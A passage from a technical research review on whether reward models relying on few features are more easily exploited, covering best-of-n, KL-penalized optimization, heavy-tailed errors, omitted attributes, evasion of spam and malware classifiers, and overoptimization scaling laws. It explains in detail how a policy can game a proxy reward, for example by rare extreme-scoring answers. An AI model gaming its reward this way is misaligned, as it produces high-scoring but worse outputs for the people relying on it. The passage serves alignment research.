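The gain in proxy reward from best-of-n depends only on the distribution of scores, which is the same for both rewards, so the gain is the same for both at every n. With n = 19, the KL divergence is 2.00 nats and the highest-scoring answer averages 1.84, a little below the ceiling of 2 for that KL budget.

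The two rewards are no longer equally exploitable if features have limits. Suppose each feature is a coin flip worth +1 or −1, such as whether the answer opens with praise. Under the concentrated reward, the policy can gain 1 point with 0.69 nats of KL divergence, but then every answer opens with praise and the reward can't rise further. Under the spread-out reward, it gains 1.99 points with 2 nats and could eventually gain 10, so concentration protects the reward model in this case. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n also fails in such cases. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples with a few rare, high-scoring outcomes, where the formula keeps rising with n but the true divergence levels off until n is large enough for the samples to include the next one.

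In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the exact optimum is the same tilted policy, so the two rewards tie there too. But real training doesn't reach that optimum, and a language model can change some features far more readily than others. Suppose it can move only five of the 100 features, with a KL divergence of at most 2 nats. It gains 0.45 points from the spread-out reward, whichever five they are. It gains 2 points from the concentrated reward if x_1 is among the five and nothing if it isn't. If the five were drawn at random, the average gain from the concentrated reward would be only 0.1 points. The intuition that concentrated rewards are easy to exploit therefore also depends on the dominant feature tending to be easy to change, like length or praise.

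Prompt editing comes closest to an attack with a limit on total change. Someone who adds "write long answers with headings" to the policy's instructions, or appends a flattering sentence to an answer, changes a few recognizable properties and leaves the rest roughly alone. A reward with one large weight should be more vulnerable to such edits. The match is loose, though, because one added sentence can change many internal features at once, so a limit on added words doesn't necessarily limit the total change in features.

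Monitoring could impose a limit on each feature. If developers track features such as length, headings and hedging, and stop training when any of them drifts too far, the optimizer can still change every feature a little, which makes a spread-out reward more dangerous than a concentrated one.

This also bears on the weaker hypothesis that the two kinds of reward fail differently. At 2 nats from the starting model, both policies earn the same proxy reward, but only the one trained on the concentrated reward has an obvious quirk. Its average value of x_1 is higher than that of 97.7% of the starting model's answers. Under the spread-out reward, the average value of each feature is higher than in only 57.9% of them. Someone checking a single feature would need about 100 times as many answers to detect this smaller shift with the same confidence.

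### From proxy reward to gold reward

A gain in proxy reward is harmless if the gold reward rises with it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gold gain equals the covariance, across the starting model's answers, between the gold reward and the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability. If the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal, as they are when both are linear in the example's features, this reduces to

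gold gain = ρ × σ_gold × √(2K)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards on the starting model's answers. With a correlation of 0.6, a gold standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 2 nats, the proxy gains 2 points and the gold reward 1.2. Concentration affects the result only if it affects the correlation.

The correlation can be calculated from the reward model's accuracy. If the test pairs come from the starting model and the gold reward decides which answer is better, the proxy picks the better answer with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or 70.5% for a correlation of 0.6. In this setting, two reward models with equal accuracy are therefore equally exploitable, and the stronger version of the hypothesis is false. The gold reward also keeps rising, though it falls steadily further behind the proxy, so a linear model can't explain overoptimization.

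The gold reward peaks only if the harm grows faster than the benefit. Suppose the gold reward equals the proxy reward minus a penalty for extreme feature values in either direction. If the penalty is the sum of the squared features, shifting a feature's average by μ raises the expected penalty by μ². At 2 nats, the total increase is 4 units under both rewards, so they tie again.

If the penalty is the sum of the fourth powers, a shift of μ raises it by 6μ² + μ⁴. The first term again adds 24 units in both cases. The second adds 16 under the concentrated reward and only 0.16 under the spread-out one, for totals of 40 and 24.16. The concentrated reward now leads to more harm because moving one feature a long way raises the penalty disproportionately.

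Concentration can make the gold reward peak much earlier. If the gold reward is the proxy minus one hundredth of the fourth-power penalty, both proxies correlate at 0.71 with their gold rewards on the starting model's answers. Yet the gold reward peaks at 3.3 nats under the concentrated reward and at about 25 nats under the spread-out one, as the stronger version of the hypothesis predicts.

A penalty that grows more slowly has the opposite effect. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute values, its expected value rises by 1.22 units under the concentrated reward and 1.59 under the spread-out one. Real harms could follow either pattern. The harm from length accelerates over some range, since a hundred unnecessary words are a nuisance but ten thousand make an answer useless. But once an answer has endorsed a user's false belief, further agreement may do little extra damage.

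In best-of-n, the features affect the gold reward only through one curve, the average gold reward of answers at each percentile of the proxy score. Raising n only shifts weight toward the higher percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues use this to prove that, as n grows, the gold reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They prove the same for the KL-optimal policy as its penalty weakens.

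Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded gold reward, but it does not hold for all of them. For example, suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score are good, as are those above the 99th, and all others are bad. The chance that best-of-n picks a good answer rises to 63% at n = 3, falls to 29% at n = 25 and is back at 63% by n = 100. The theorem does hold if the gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. We can then speak of a single budget at which the gold reward peaks, for both concentrated and spread-out rewards.

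The same curve also shows that, with fourth-power harm, the concentrated reward is more harmful only above a proxy score of about 2.33, which roughly 1% of the starting model's answers exceed. Among answers that score exactly 2, the average penalty is 13 units above normal for the concentrated reward and 18 for the spread-out one. At a score of 3, the figures are 78 and 48. The KL-optimal policy passes 2.33 sooner than best-of-n because it shifts the whole bell curve, so with an average of 2 it often produces answers that score 3 or 4, while best-of-n scores bunch together. So with fourth-power harm, mild best-of-n would not show the disadvantage of concentration, but stronger optimization would.

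### Heavy tails

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, but they may be more common among a reward model's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. They find that how much a KL penalty helps depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

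They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed on the starting model's answers, then for any target average reward and any limit on KL divergence, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Such a policy behaves like the starting model almost all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. For example, if the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, the starting model exceeds 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that does so once in a thousand answers raises the average score by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. With a normally distributed reward of variance 1, the same gain would require at least 1.1 nats. Raising the threshold above 1,000 further reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain.

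If the extreme scores come from the error rather than real quality, the gold reward hardly changes, because 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely lead to different policies.

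With light tails, a limited KL budget allows only a limited gain in proxy reward. If the error is also independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's gold reward grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time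 would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

So these two reward models appear to have light tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, because answers that push the error up may also activate features that people dislike. They also point out that errors can cause overoptimization even if they average zero at every level of quality. If the errors are large only for middling answers, a high threshold on the proxy score selects middling answers.

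Concentration can also matter by thickening the reward's tails, because extreme totals are rarer when many independent features are added up. If the 100 normal features are replaced with exponential ones, shifted to have an average of 0, the optimal policy at 2 nats gains 3.5 points from the concentrated reward and 2.1 from the spread-out one. Exponential features have thicker upper tails than normal ones, but their tails are still light by the definition above. Mroueh proves that for tails of this kind the gain is at most σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures how thick the tail is. For a weighted sum of independent features, c is proportional to the largest weight, so dividing the weight equally among 100 features cuts cK to a tenth. The limit is therefore 4 points for the concentrated reward and 2.2 for the spread-out one.

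Heavy tails don't average out this way. When a sum of power-law features is very large, it is almost always because one feature is enormous, not because many are fairly large. Suppose each feature exceeds t with probability 1/t³. To push the spread-out reward above 1,000, a single feature has to exceed 10,000, which has a probability of one in a trillion. Any of the 100 features could do this, so the total probability is one in ten billion. That is a tenth of the probability for the concentrated reward, but the tail has the same shape. Gaining 1.5 points takes 0.015 nats with the spread-out reward and 0.013 with the concentrated one.

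The exploiting policy would also look much the same in both cases. Its few extreme answers would each get their score from one feature, even though the spread-out reward weights all features equally. All of this assumes that the features are independent. If the same quirk of the text raises all 100 features together, summing them doesn't thin the tail.

### Leaving features out and weighting them unevenly

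The harm discussed so far comes from features that the reward includes. But a policy can also do harm by neglecting something the reward omits, and we might expect a reward that relies on few features to omit more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this with a world described by several attributes, all of which people value. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering another. The optimizer's proxy includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes in the proxy.

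Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility below any given level, under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. They illustrate the problem with a content recommender that should serve ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. When the proxy counts any two of the four and omits the others, true utility rises at first and later falls below its starting level.

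This recommender also favors the hypothesis, but only because its true utility weights the four attributes equally. If no attribute can go below zero, a short calculation shows that optimizing any proxy with no negative weights yields a true utility of 10 times the square root of the proxy's participation ratio. That is 20 if all four weights are equal, 14.1 if the proxy counts two attributes equally and 10 if it counts one. If people cared ten times as much about one attribute as about each of the others, optimizing a proxy that counted only that attribute would achieve 98.5% of the best possible utility, compared with 64% for an evenly weighted proxy.

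So exploitability depends on whether the proxy's weights match the true ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model from economics, in which an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns on each. The agent shifts effort away from the dimensions where the reward's weight is lowest relative to the true weight. Dimensions that the reward omits have the lowest ratio, so they lose the most effort. An uneven reward does no harm in this model if people's values are uneven in the same way.

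Leaving an attribute out is much worse than giving it a small weight. Suppose the recommender instead has a total resource budget of 4, and an attribute at level s costs e^s. The best state has all four attributes at 0, for a true utility of 0. A proxy that weights revenue ten times as heavily as each of the other three attributes yields a true utility of −2.4. A proxy that weights three attributes equally and omits the fourth drives the fourth to its minimum. If that minimum is −100, true utility is about −99. The second proxy is less concentrated, with a participation ratio of 3 against 1.6, but its outcome is far worse. Even a small weight eventually stops the optimizer from cutting an attribute further, because each cut saves fewer resources than the last.

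Rewarding every attribute people value doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every such attribute but get the trade-offs between them wrong. Optimizing such a proxy leads to a state where no attribute can be raised without lowering another, but any state of that kind, including the one people like least, can result from optimizing some proxy. In their example, a restaurant's AI agent that is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. Whether this happens depends on the proxy and on which combinations of attributes are feasible.

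These models concern properties of the world that people value, whereas concentration is about features inside a reward model. Counting those features therefore doesn't show which valued properties the reward model misses. A single dominant feature may combine accuracy, relevance and clarity, while a reward model that uses hundreds of features may have none that responds to whether a cited study exists.

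A proxy with few attributes can also be useful when it is optimized only slightly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy counts the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and the optimizer wastes no resources, then small increases in the proxy also increase true utility. A concentrated reward could therefore perform well at a low KL budget and badly at a high one.

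### When theory supports the hypothesis

For two equally accurate reward models, these calculations support the stronger version of the hypothesis if the policy can change the dominant feature unusually easily, if that feature's extreme values do disproportionate harm, if the features have moderately thick tails and are independent enough that adding them together thins the tails, or if the concentrated reward gives almost no weight to something people value. Any one of these conditions is enough unless something offsets it. Theory supports the opposite conclusion if the dominant feature soon reaches a limit, if harm levels off, or if monitoring restricts how far each feature can drift. The weaker version requires only that the features correspond to properties a person could recognize.

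Researchers could check much of this without training a policy. The covariance formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues needs only samples from the starting model, scored by both the proxy and the gold reward. In their experiments, estimates of the achievable gain typically stabilized with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly for weak KL penalties. Researchers could apply the formula to pairs of reward models with equal accuracy but different participation ratios, and measure how far the gold reward lags behind the proxy at each budget. But the formula describes the ideal optimizer, so it would not capture any effect that arises because some features are easier to learn than others.

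## Has uneven reliance predicted attacks on other classifiers?

The most direct tests of whether relying on few features makes a model easier to exploit come from computer security and image recognition. In these tests, an attacker edits an email, an app or an image so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Many of the classifiers are linear, like the last layer of a reward model, and choose a label by comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

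### Spam filters

A simple spam filter has one yes-or-no feature for each word. Training gives the largest weights to the words that best separate spam from ordinary mail, and a spammer can often guess which words those are. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, argued that a filter with more even weights would force the spammer to change more words. One of their methods trains several filters, each on a random subset of the words, and averages the weights. Filters trained without the strongest words rely on weaker ones, so the average is more even. Globerson and Roweis (2006) had already objected that spreading the weights is too generic a defence. They trained filters to withstand the deletion of the features whose loss would hurt the filter most.

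Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, tested the argument on a public collection of 75,419 emails. They trained linear filters with either logistic regression or a support vector machine (SVM), and made the weights more even by averaging them across filters. They trained each filter on either a random subset of the words, as Kolcz and Teo had done, or a random sample of the emails. Their simulated spammer knew the weights and changed the most heavily weighted words first.

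Classifiers with more even weights were usually more robust. Averaging over samples of emails raised the SVM's evenness from 0.23 to between 0.25 and 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, and always made it more robust. But averaging over subsets of words, which also raised evenness to as much as 0.25, never made the SVM more robust.

The benefit also depended on what the spammer knew. SpamAssassin, a filter in real use, adds up the weighted results of several hundred yes-or-no tests, and its developers adjust the weights by hand. Those weights had an evenness of 0.60, compared with 0.20 for logistic regression and 0.15 for an SVM trained on the same tests. The hand-adjusted filter was much more robust than the other two against an attacker who knew the weights, but the two uneven filters did better when the attacker picked features at random.

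The reason is that a random choice usually misses the few features that matter most, as with the policy in the previous section that could move only five randomly drawn features. Evenly spread weights help against an attacker who can find the largest weights but can hurt against one who can't. The attacker's knowledge also made a large difference in the email experiments, where doing the same damage to the logistic regression filter took fewer than 20 changed words with full knowledge of the weights, more than 60 with partial knowledge and more than 400 with none.

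### Capping the weights of a malware detector

Drebin is a malware detector that describes an Android app by more than a million yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses it contains. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sec-SVM, which adds an upper and a lower limit to every weight in Drebin's linear SVM.

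Changing K yes-or-no features can lower an app's score by at most the sum of the K largest weights, ignoring sign. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. An app that scores 3 points above the threshold might therefore get past the standard detector with two changes, but it would need at least six to get past Sec-SVM.

Demontis and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless apps, then let an attacker who knew the weights edit the malware. The standard detector caught only 60% of the malware after the attacker changed two features, while Sec-SVM fell to that rate only after fifteen changes. Without an attack, Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware than the standard detector.

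This is good evidence that evenness itself can help, because the two detectors learned from the same data with the same loss and differed mainly in the limits on their weights. The advantage was much smaller against disguises that weren't aimed at any of the detectors. When a commercial tool obscured the malware's code, Sec-SVM typically still caught more of it than the standard SVM, but both always caught at least 90%.

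Evenly spread weights don't protect a detector indefinitely. Demontis and colleagues also simulated an attacker who changes malware, feature by feature, to resemble harmless apps. After enough changes, the two kinds of app had almost the same features, and no choice of weights could have separated them.

### Can evenness predict robustness?

Melis and colleagues asked whether they could judge a detector's robustness from its attributions alone, without simulating attacks. They trained five detectors on Drebin's features: logistic regression, ridge regression (a linear method with a squared-error loss), the standard linear SVM, a nonlinear SVM and Sec-SVM. One dataset had 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012. The other, Tesseract, had 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016.

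The attacker knew each detector completely but could only add features, up to a fixed number, because removing a feature might break the malware. Adding an unused permission leaves it working. For each attacked app, the researchers computed e^(−loss), which is close to 1 when the detector still confidently flags the app and close to 0 when the app evades detection. The robustness score averages this value over attacks of different sizes.

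They compared robustness with the evenness of three kinds of attribution. The gradient measures how much the score changes per unit change in each feature. Gradient*Input multiplies this by the feature's value, so features that the app lacks get zero. Integrated Gradients gives the same result as Gradient*Input for linear detectors if its path starts from an empty input, as it did here. The table gives the rank correlation between robustness and the evenness of the Integrated Gradients attributions, measured by E1, which is based on the Gini index.

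| Detector | Drebin data | Tesseract data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Linear SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.42 |

All the p-values are below 0.00001 on the Drebin data. On Tesseract they are below 0.001, except for ridge regression, where the p-value is below 0.01. With E2, which compares the total contribution with the largest one, the correlation for ridge regression on Tesseract drops to 0.08. Melis and colleagues write that every p-value for these two attribution methods on Tesseract is below 0.01, but their table lists this one only as below 0.1. They plotted 100 apps, and in a sample of that size a correlation of 0.08 would be indistinguishable from chance.

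Evenness computed from the plain gradient either failed to predict robustness or predicted it in the wrong direction. A linear detector's gradient is just its list of weights, which is the same for every app, so evenness doesn't vary and can't correlate with anything. For the nonlinear SVM, the ordinary correlation between E1 and robustness was 0.04 on Drebin (p = 0.71) and −0.78 on Tesseract. This is another reason to measure concentration in a reward model by what features contribute to actual answers rather than by their weights.

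I think these correlations are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they look, because each one compares different apps under a single detector. In a linear detector, an added feature lowers the score by that feature's weight, and the best features to add are nearly the same for every app. The number of additions an app needs to evade detection therefore depends mostly on its starting score, and not directly on how evenly its existing features contribute. Apps with many suspicious features tend to have both high starting scores and even attributions, so evenness would correlate with the number of additions needed even if it offered no protection.

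Melis and colleagues also examine two malware apps. The first, from the FakeInstaller family, had ten top features that each supplied between 3.5% and 10.4% of the total contribution under the nonlinear SVM, compared with between 3.4% and 3.5% under Sec-SVM. This app needed 31 added features to evade Sec-SVM and considerably fewer to evade the nonlinear SVM. The second app, from the Plankton family, needed 39 added features to evade Sec-SVM and 31 to evade the nonlinear SVM.

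For each app, the more even detector was harder to fool. Comparing the apps under Sec-SVM gives the opposite result, because FakeInstaller had more even attributions (E1 of 0.73 against 0.63 for Plankton) but needed fewer additions to evade detection. This may be because Plankton had more features, which evenness alone doesn't take into account. The published percentages imply that the evenness figures cover 43 features for FakeInstaller and about 204 for Plankton. Dividing the total contribution by the largest one gives an effective count of about 28 features for FakeInstaller and 108 for Plankton, so the app with the higher count also needed more additions.

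To test whether some designs are safer than others, Melis and colleagues also compared each detector's average evenness with its average detection rate when 1 to 50 features were added. The more even detectors had higher detection rates, with p-values mostly below 0.01 for Gradient*Input and Integrated Gradients. But there are only five designs, and one of them, Sec-SVM, was built to have even weights as a defence against this kind of attack. Training on five random splits of the data shows that the result is stable, but it doesn't add more designs. Without Sec-SVM there are only four, which is too few to establish a general rule.

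So the comparison mainly confirms that capping the weights works. Melis and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that change few features, in detectors with only yes-or-no features. They suggest testing other detectors and adding a penalty for uneven attributions during training. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison since then with a large set of designs.

### Robust training that makes attributions sparser

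*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found a link in the other direction. In adversarial training, an attacker alters each training example to maximize the model's loss, and the model learns from the altered version. In this paper, the attacker could change every input at once, but each by at most a small amount ε.

As the previous section explained, such an attacker can move a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Even a small weight on a nearly useless feature adds to that sum and lets the attacker move the score further.

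Chalasani and colleagues prove that, in one-layer models, a single step of such training shrinks the weights of certain weak features on average. Suppose each feature's values are centered midway between its averages for the two classes. The feature's strength is then the average of its value times the label, which is +1 or −1. If a feature is independent of the others within each class and its weight already has the correct sign, the expected change in the size of that weight is at most a positive number times (strength − ε). With ε at 0.1, a feature of strength 0.05 loses weight on average, while one of strength 0.3 can gain it. Ordinary training has no such cutoff and can leave many weak features with sizable weights. The theorem does not cover the final result of training.

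The effect also appeared in experiments with deep networks. The next table shows how much the Gini index of Integrated Gradients attributions rose compared with ordinary training, and how much accuracy on unaltered data fell. It also includes ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, a standard way to make weights sparse.

| Dataset | Adversarial training: Gini increase | Accuracy lost | Weight penalty: Gini increase | Accuracy lost |
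|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (color photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (edible or not) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

Both methods worked about equally well on the last two datasets. The models for those datasets had one layer, so sparse weights led directly to sparse attributions. In the deep networks used for the three image datasets, penalizing the weights barely changed the attributions. The sparsity of a deep network's weights is therefore a poor guide to how many inputs an output depends on.

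These experiments show that training for robustness produces sparser attributions, but not that making a model sparser makes it robust. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* tested whether it does by gradually removing weights from dense linear classifiers for MNIST. In line with the theory, the sparser versions tended to be more accurate when an attacker could shift every pixel by up to 0.1, but had no advantage when the limit was on the sum of squared changes. Removing too many weights hurt accuracy even without an attack. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, also found that sparsity helps against small changes to every pixel, but their defense was a preprocessing step that exploited sparsity in the images rather than in the classifier's weights.

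### Why the two findings agree

Both sides of this apparent disagreement include experiments on email, so the subject matter can't explain it. Kolcz and Teo's spammer changes a few words as much as necessary and leaves the rest alone. The attacker in Chalasani and colleagues' Spambase experiment slightly changes all 57 numerical properties of an email. By the dual-norm rule from the previous section, even weights are the best defence against the first attacker, while dropping weak features helps against the second.

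Researchers have tested this explanation within single studies. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) tested classifiers on spam and malicious PDF files and reports that the right penalty on a linear classifier's weights depends on the kind of attack. Experiments in the study of sparsity and security discussed in the previous section also support the explanation. However, where small changes to many features were more likely, Demontis and colleagues judged a good compromise to be the standard SVM, whose penalty on squared weights favors neither extreme as strongly.

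Neither finding is enough to predict what will happen when a policy optimizes against a reward model, because a KL budget doesn't limit how many features change or how much each one changes. A policy might make a few large changes, like the spammer, or many small ones, like the attacker in the image experiments, or both in one training run.

The spammer's need for information may carry over better to reward models. A policy starts training without information about the reward model's weights, and training gradually reinforces the changes that raise the score. The policy therefore begins somewhat like Biggio and colleagues' uninformed attacker and becomes more like the informed one. If so, a reward model that relies on few features might be harder to exploit at first, then be exploited faster once training has reinforced the dominant feature. The first phase would be shorter the more that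 feature varies in the policy's early answers, and very short if the feature is length, which varies in almost any sample.

A malware author can also stop once the app's score falls below the threshold, whereas a policy is rewarded for any further increase in its score. Requiring fifteen changes instead of two helps a malware detector if each change risks breaking the malware, but it might only briefly delay a policy that trains for thousands of steps.

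The largest difference is that optimizing against a reward model can also change the gold reward. Adding unused permissions to malware leaves it just as harmful, so any improvement in its score is exploitation, and the number of changes needed to fool the detector fully measures how exploitable it is. But if a policy raises a reward model's dominant feature, the answers may improve too, at least for a while. Attack studies measure how easily someone can move a score, but exploitability also depends on what happens to quality when the score moves, which experiments on malware or altered images can't measure.

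## What is known to predict when a reward model fails?

Unlike attack studies, studies of overoptimization track the gold reward along with the proxy. Researchers have linked failure to reward model size, the amount of preference data, accuracy on held-out pairs, score variance and details of the training run. Most of these are easier to measure than concentration, so concentration is only worth measuring if it predicts something they don't.

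### Fitting a curve to the gold reward

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of reward model failure in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges. All the models were versions of GPT-3. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and answered a broad range of instructions. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on 90,000 labeled pairs, with another 10,000 kept for testing. Gao and colleagues optimized against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and, separately, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

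Two formulas described the average gold reward well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R is the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β·log d)

Here α describes how much gold reward increases per unit of d before overoptimization sets in, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model.

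Take best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain is then d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gold gain of 1. Best-of-n reaches 4 nats at about n = 148. By d = 4, or 16 nats, the whole gain has disappeared. In general, the peak comes at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β):

| α | β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
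| 1 | 0.125 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1) and has a height of β times that d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, this gives 7.4 nats and a gold gain of 1.36. (The second formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope there is infinite.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

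The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

The two coefficients make the hypothesis about concentration more precise. In the linear example from the theory section, the gold gain was the correlation between the two rewards times √(2K), so α is the correlation times √2 and β is zero. An α of 1 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.71 and an accuracy of 75%. If α depends on accuracy in roughly this way in practice, two equally accurate reward models have about the same α. The stronger version of the hypothesis is then that the more concentrated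 model has a larger β.

Gao and colleagues likewise attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every reward model size and vary only β. Larger reward models therefore delayed the policy's decline without making its initial improvement much faster.

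More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting new comparisons helped more than reusing old ones. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

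Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger policy did not find the reward model's flaws much sooner. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

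Gao and colleagues also asked whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, even if one was large and trained on little data and the other was small and trained on a lot. The gold scores at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. If equal loss always meant equal robustness, concentration could not explain any differences in robustness between reward models with the same loss. But Gao and colleagues did not measure concentration, and both size and data might change it. A larger reward model might be more robust partly because it draws on more features, in which case concentration would partly explain the effect of size.

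### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect of data as neat as the one for model size. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gold gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

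The K in this formula gives the familiar ceiling of σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so no method can do better than picking the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The proof covers every way of using the comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the ceiling.

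They therefore advise setting the KL budget near log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. If p is 0.01, then 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 8 nats, and doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats. There is no obvious way to measure p for a real dataset, so this advice is more useful for adjusting a budget as data accumulates than for choosing the initial one.

In their mathematical model, the gold reward levels off once the budget reaches log(pM), but it doesn't fall. This is because the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, so the two have the same average under any policy. Overoptimization happens in practice because real reward models estimate the gold reward less accurately.

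Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-n achieved at any n. They repeated the analysis with the KL-optimal reweighting of the same answers.

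The peak gain closely followed a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The line explained 97% to 99% of the variation across ten versions of each proxy with clean labels, and roughly 95% to 96% in a noisier setting where about a third of the labels differed from the clean ones. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. Growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the difference in fit was not statistically significant. Under either formula, extra data brings small returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.5 to only 3.6.

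Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and fitted only the peaks, so their experiments test the part of the formula that depends on M more than the part that depends on K.

Concentration may still matter despite this close fit. The ten versions of each proxy share an initialization and were trained on the comparisons in the same order, so they are much more alike than reward models from different developers. If concentration changed steadily as the data accumulated, its effect could not be separated from that of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, varied size and data without measuring which features the reward models relied on.

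### Equal accuracy, unequal results

Developers mostly compare reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimization. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

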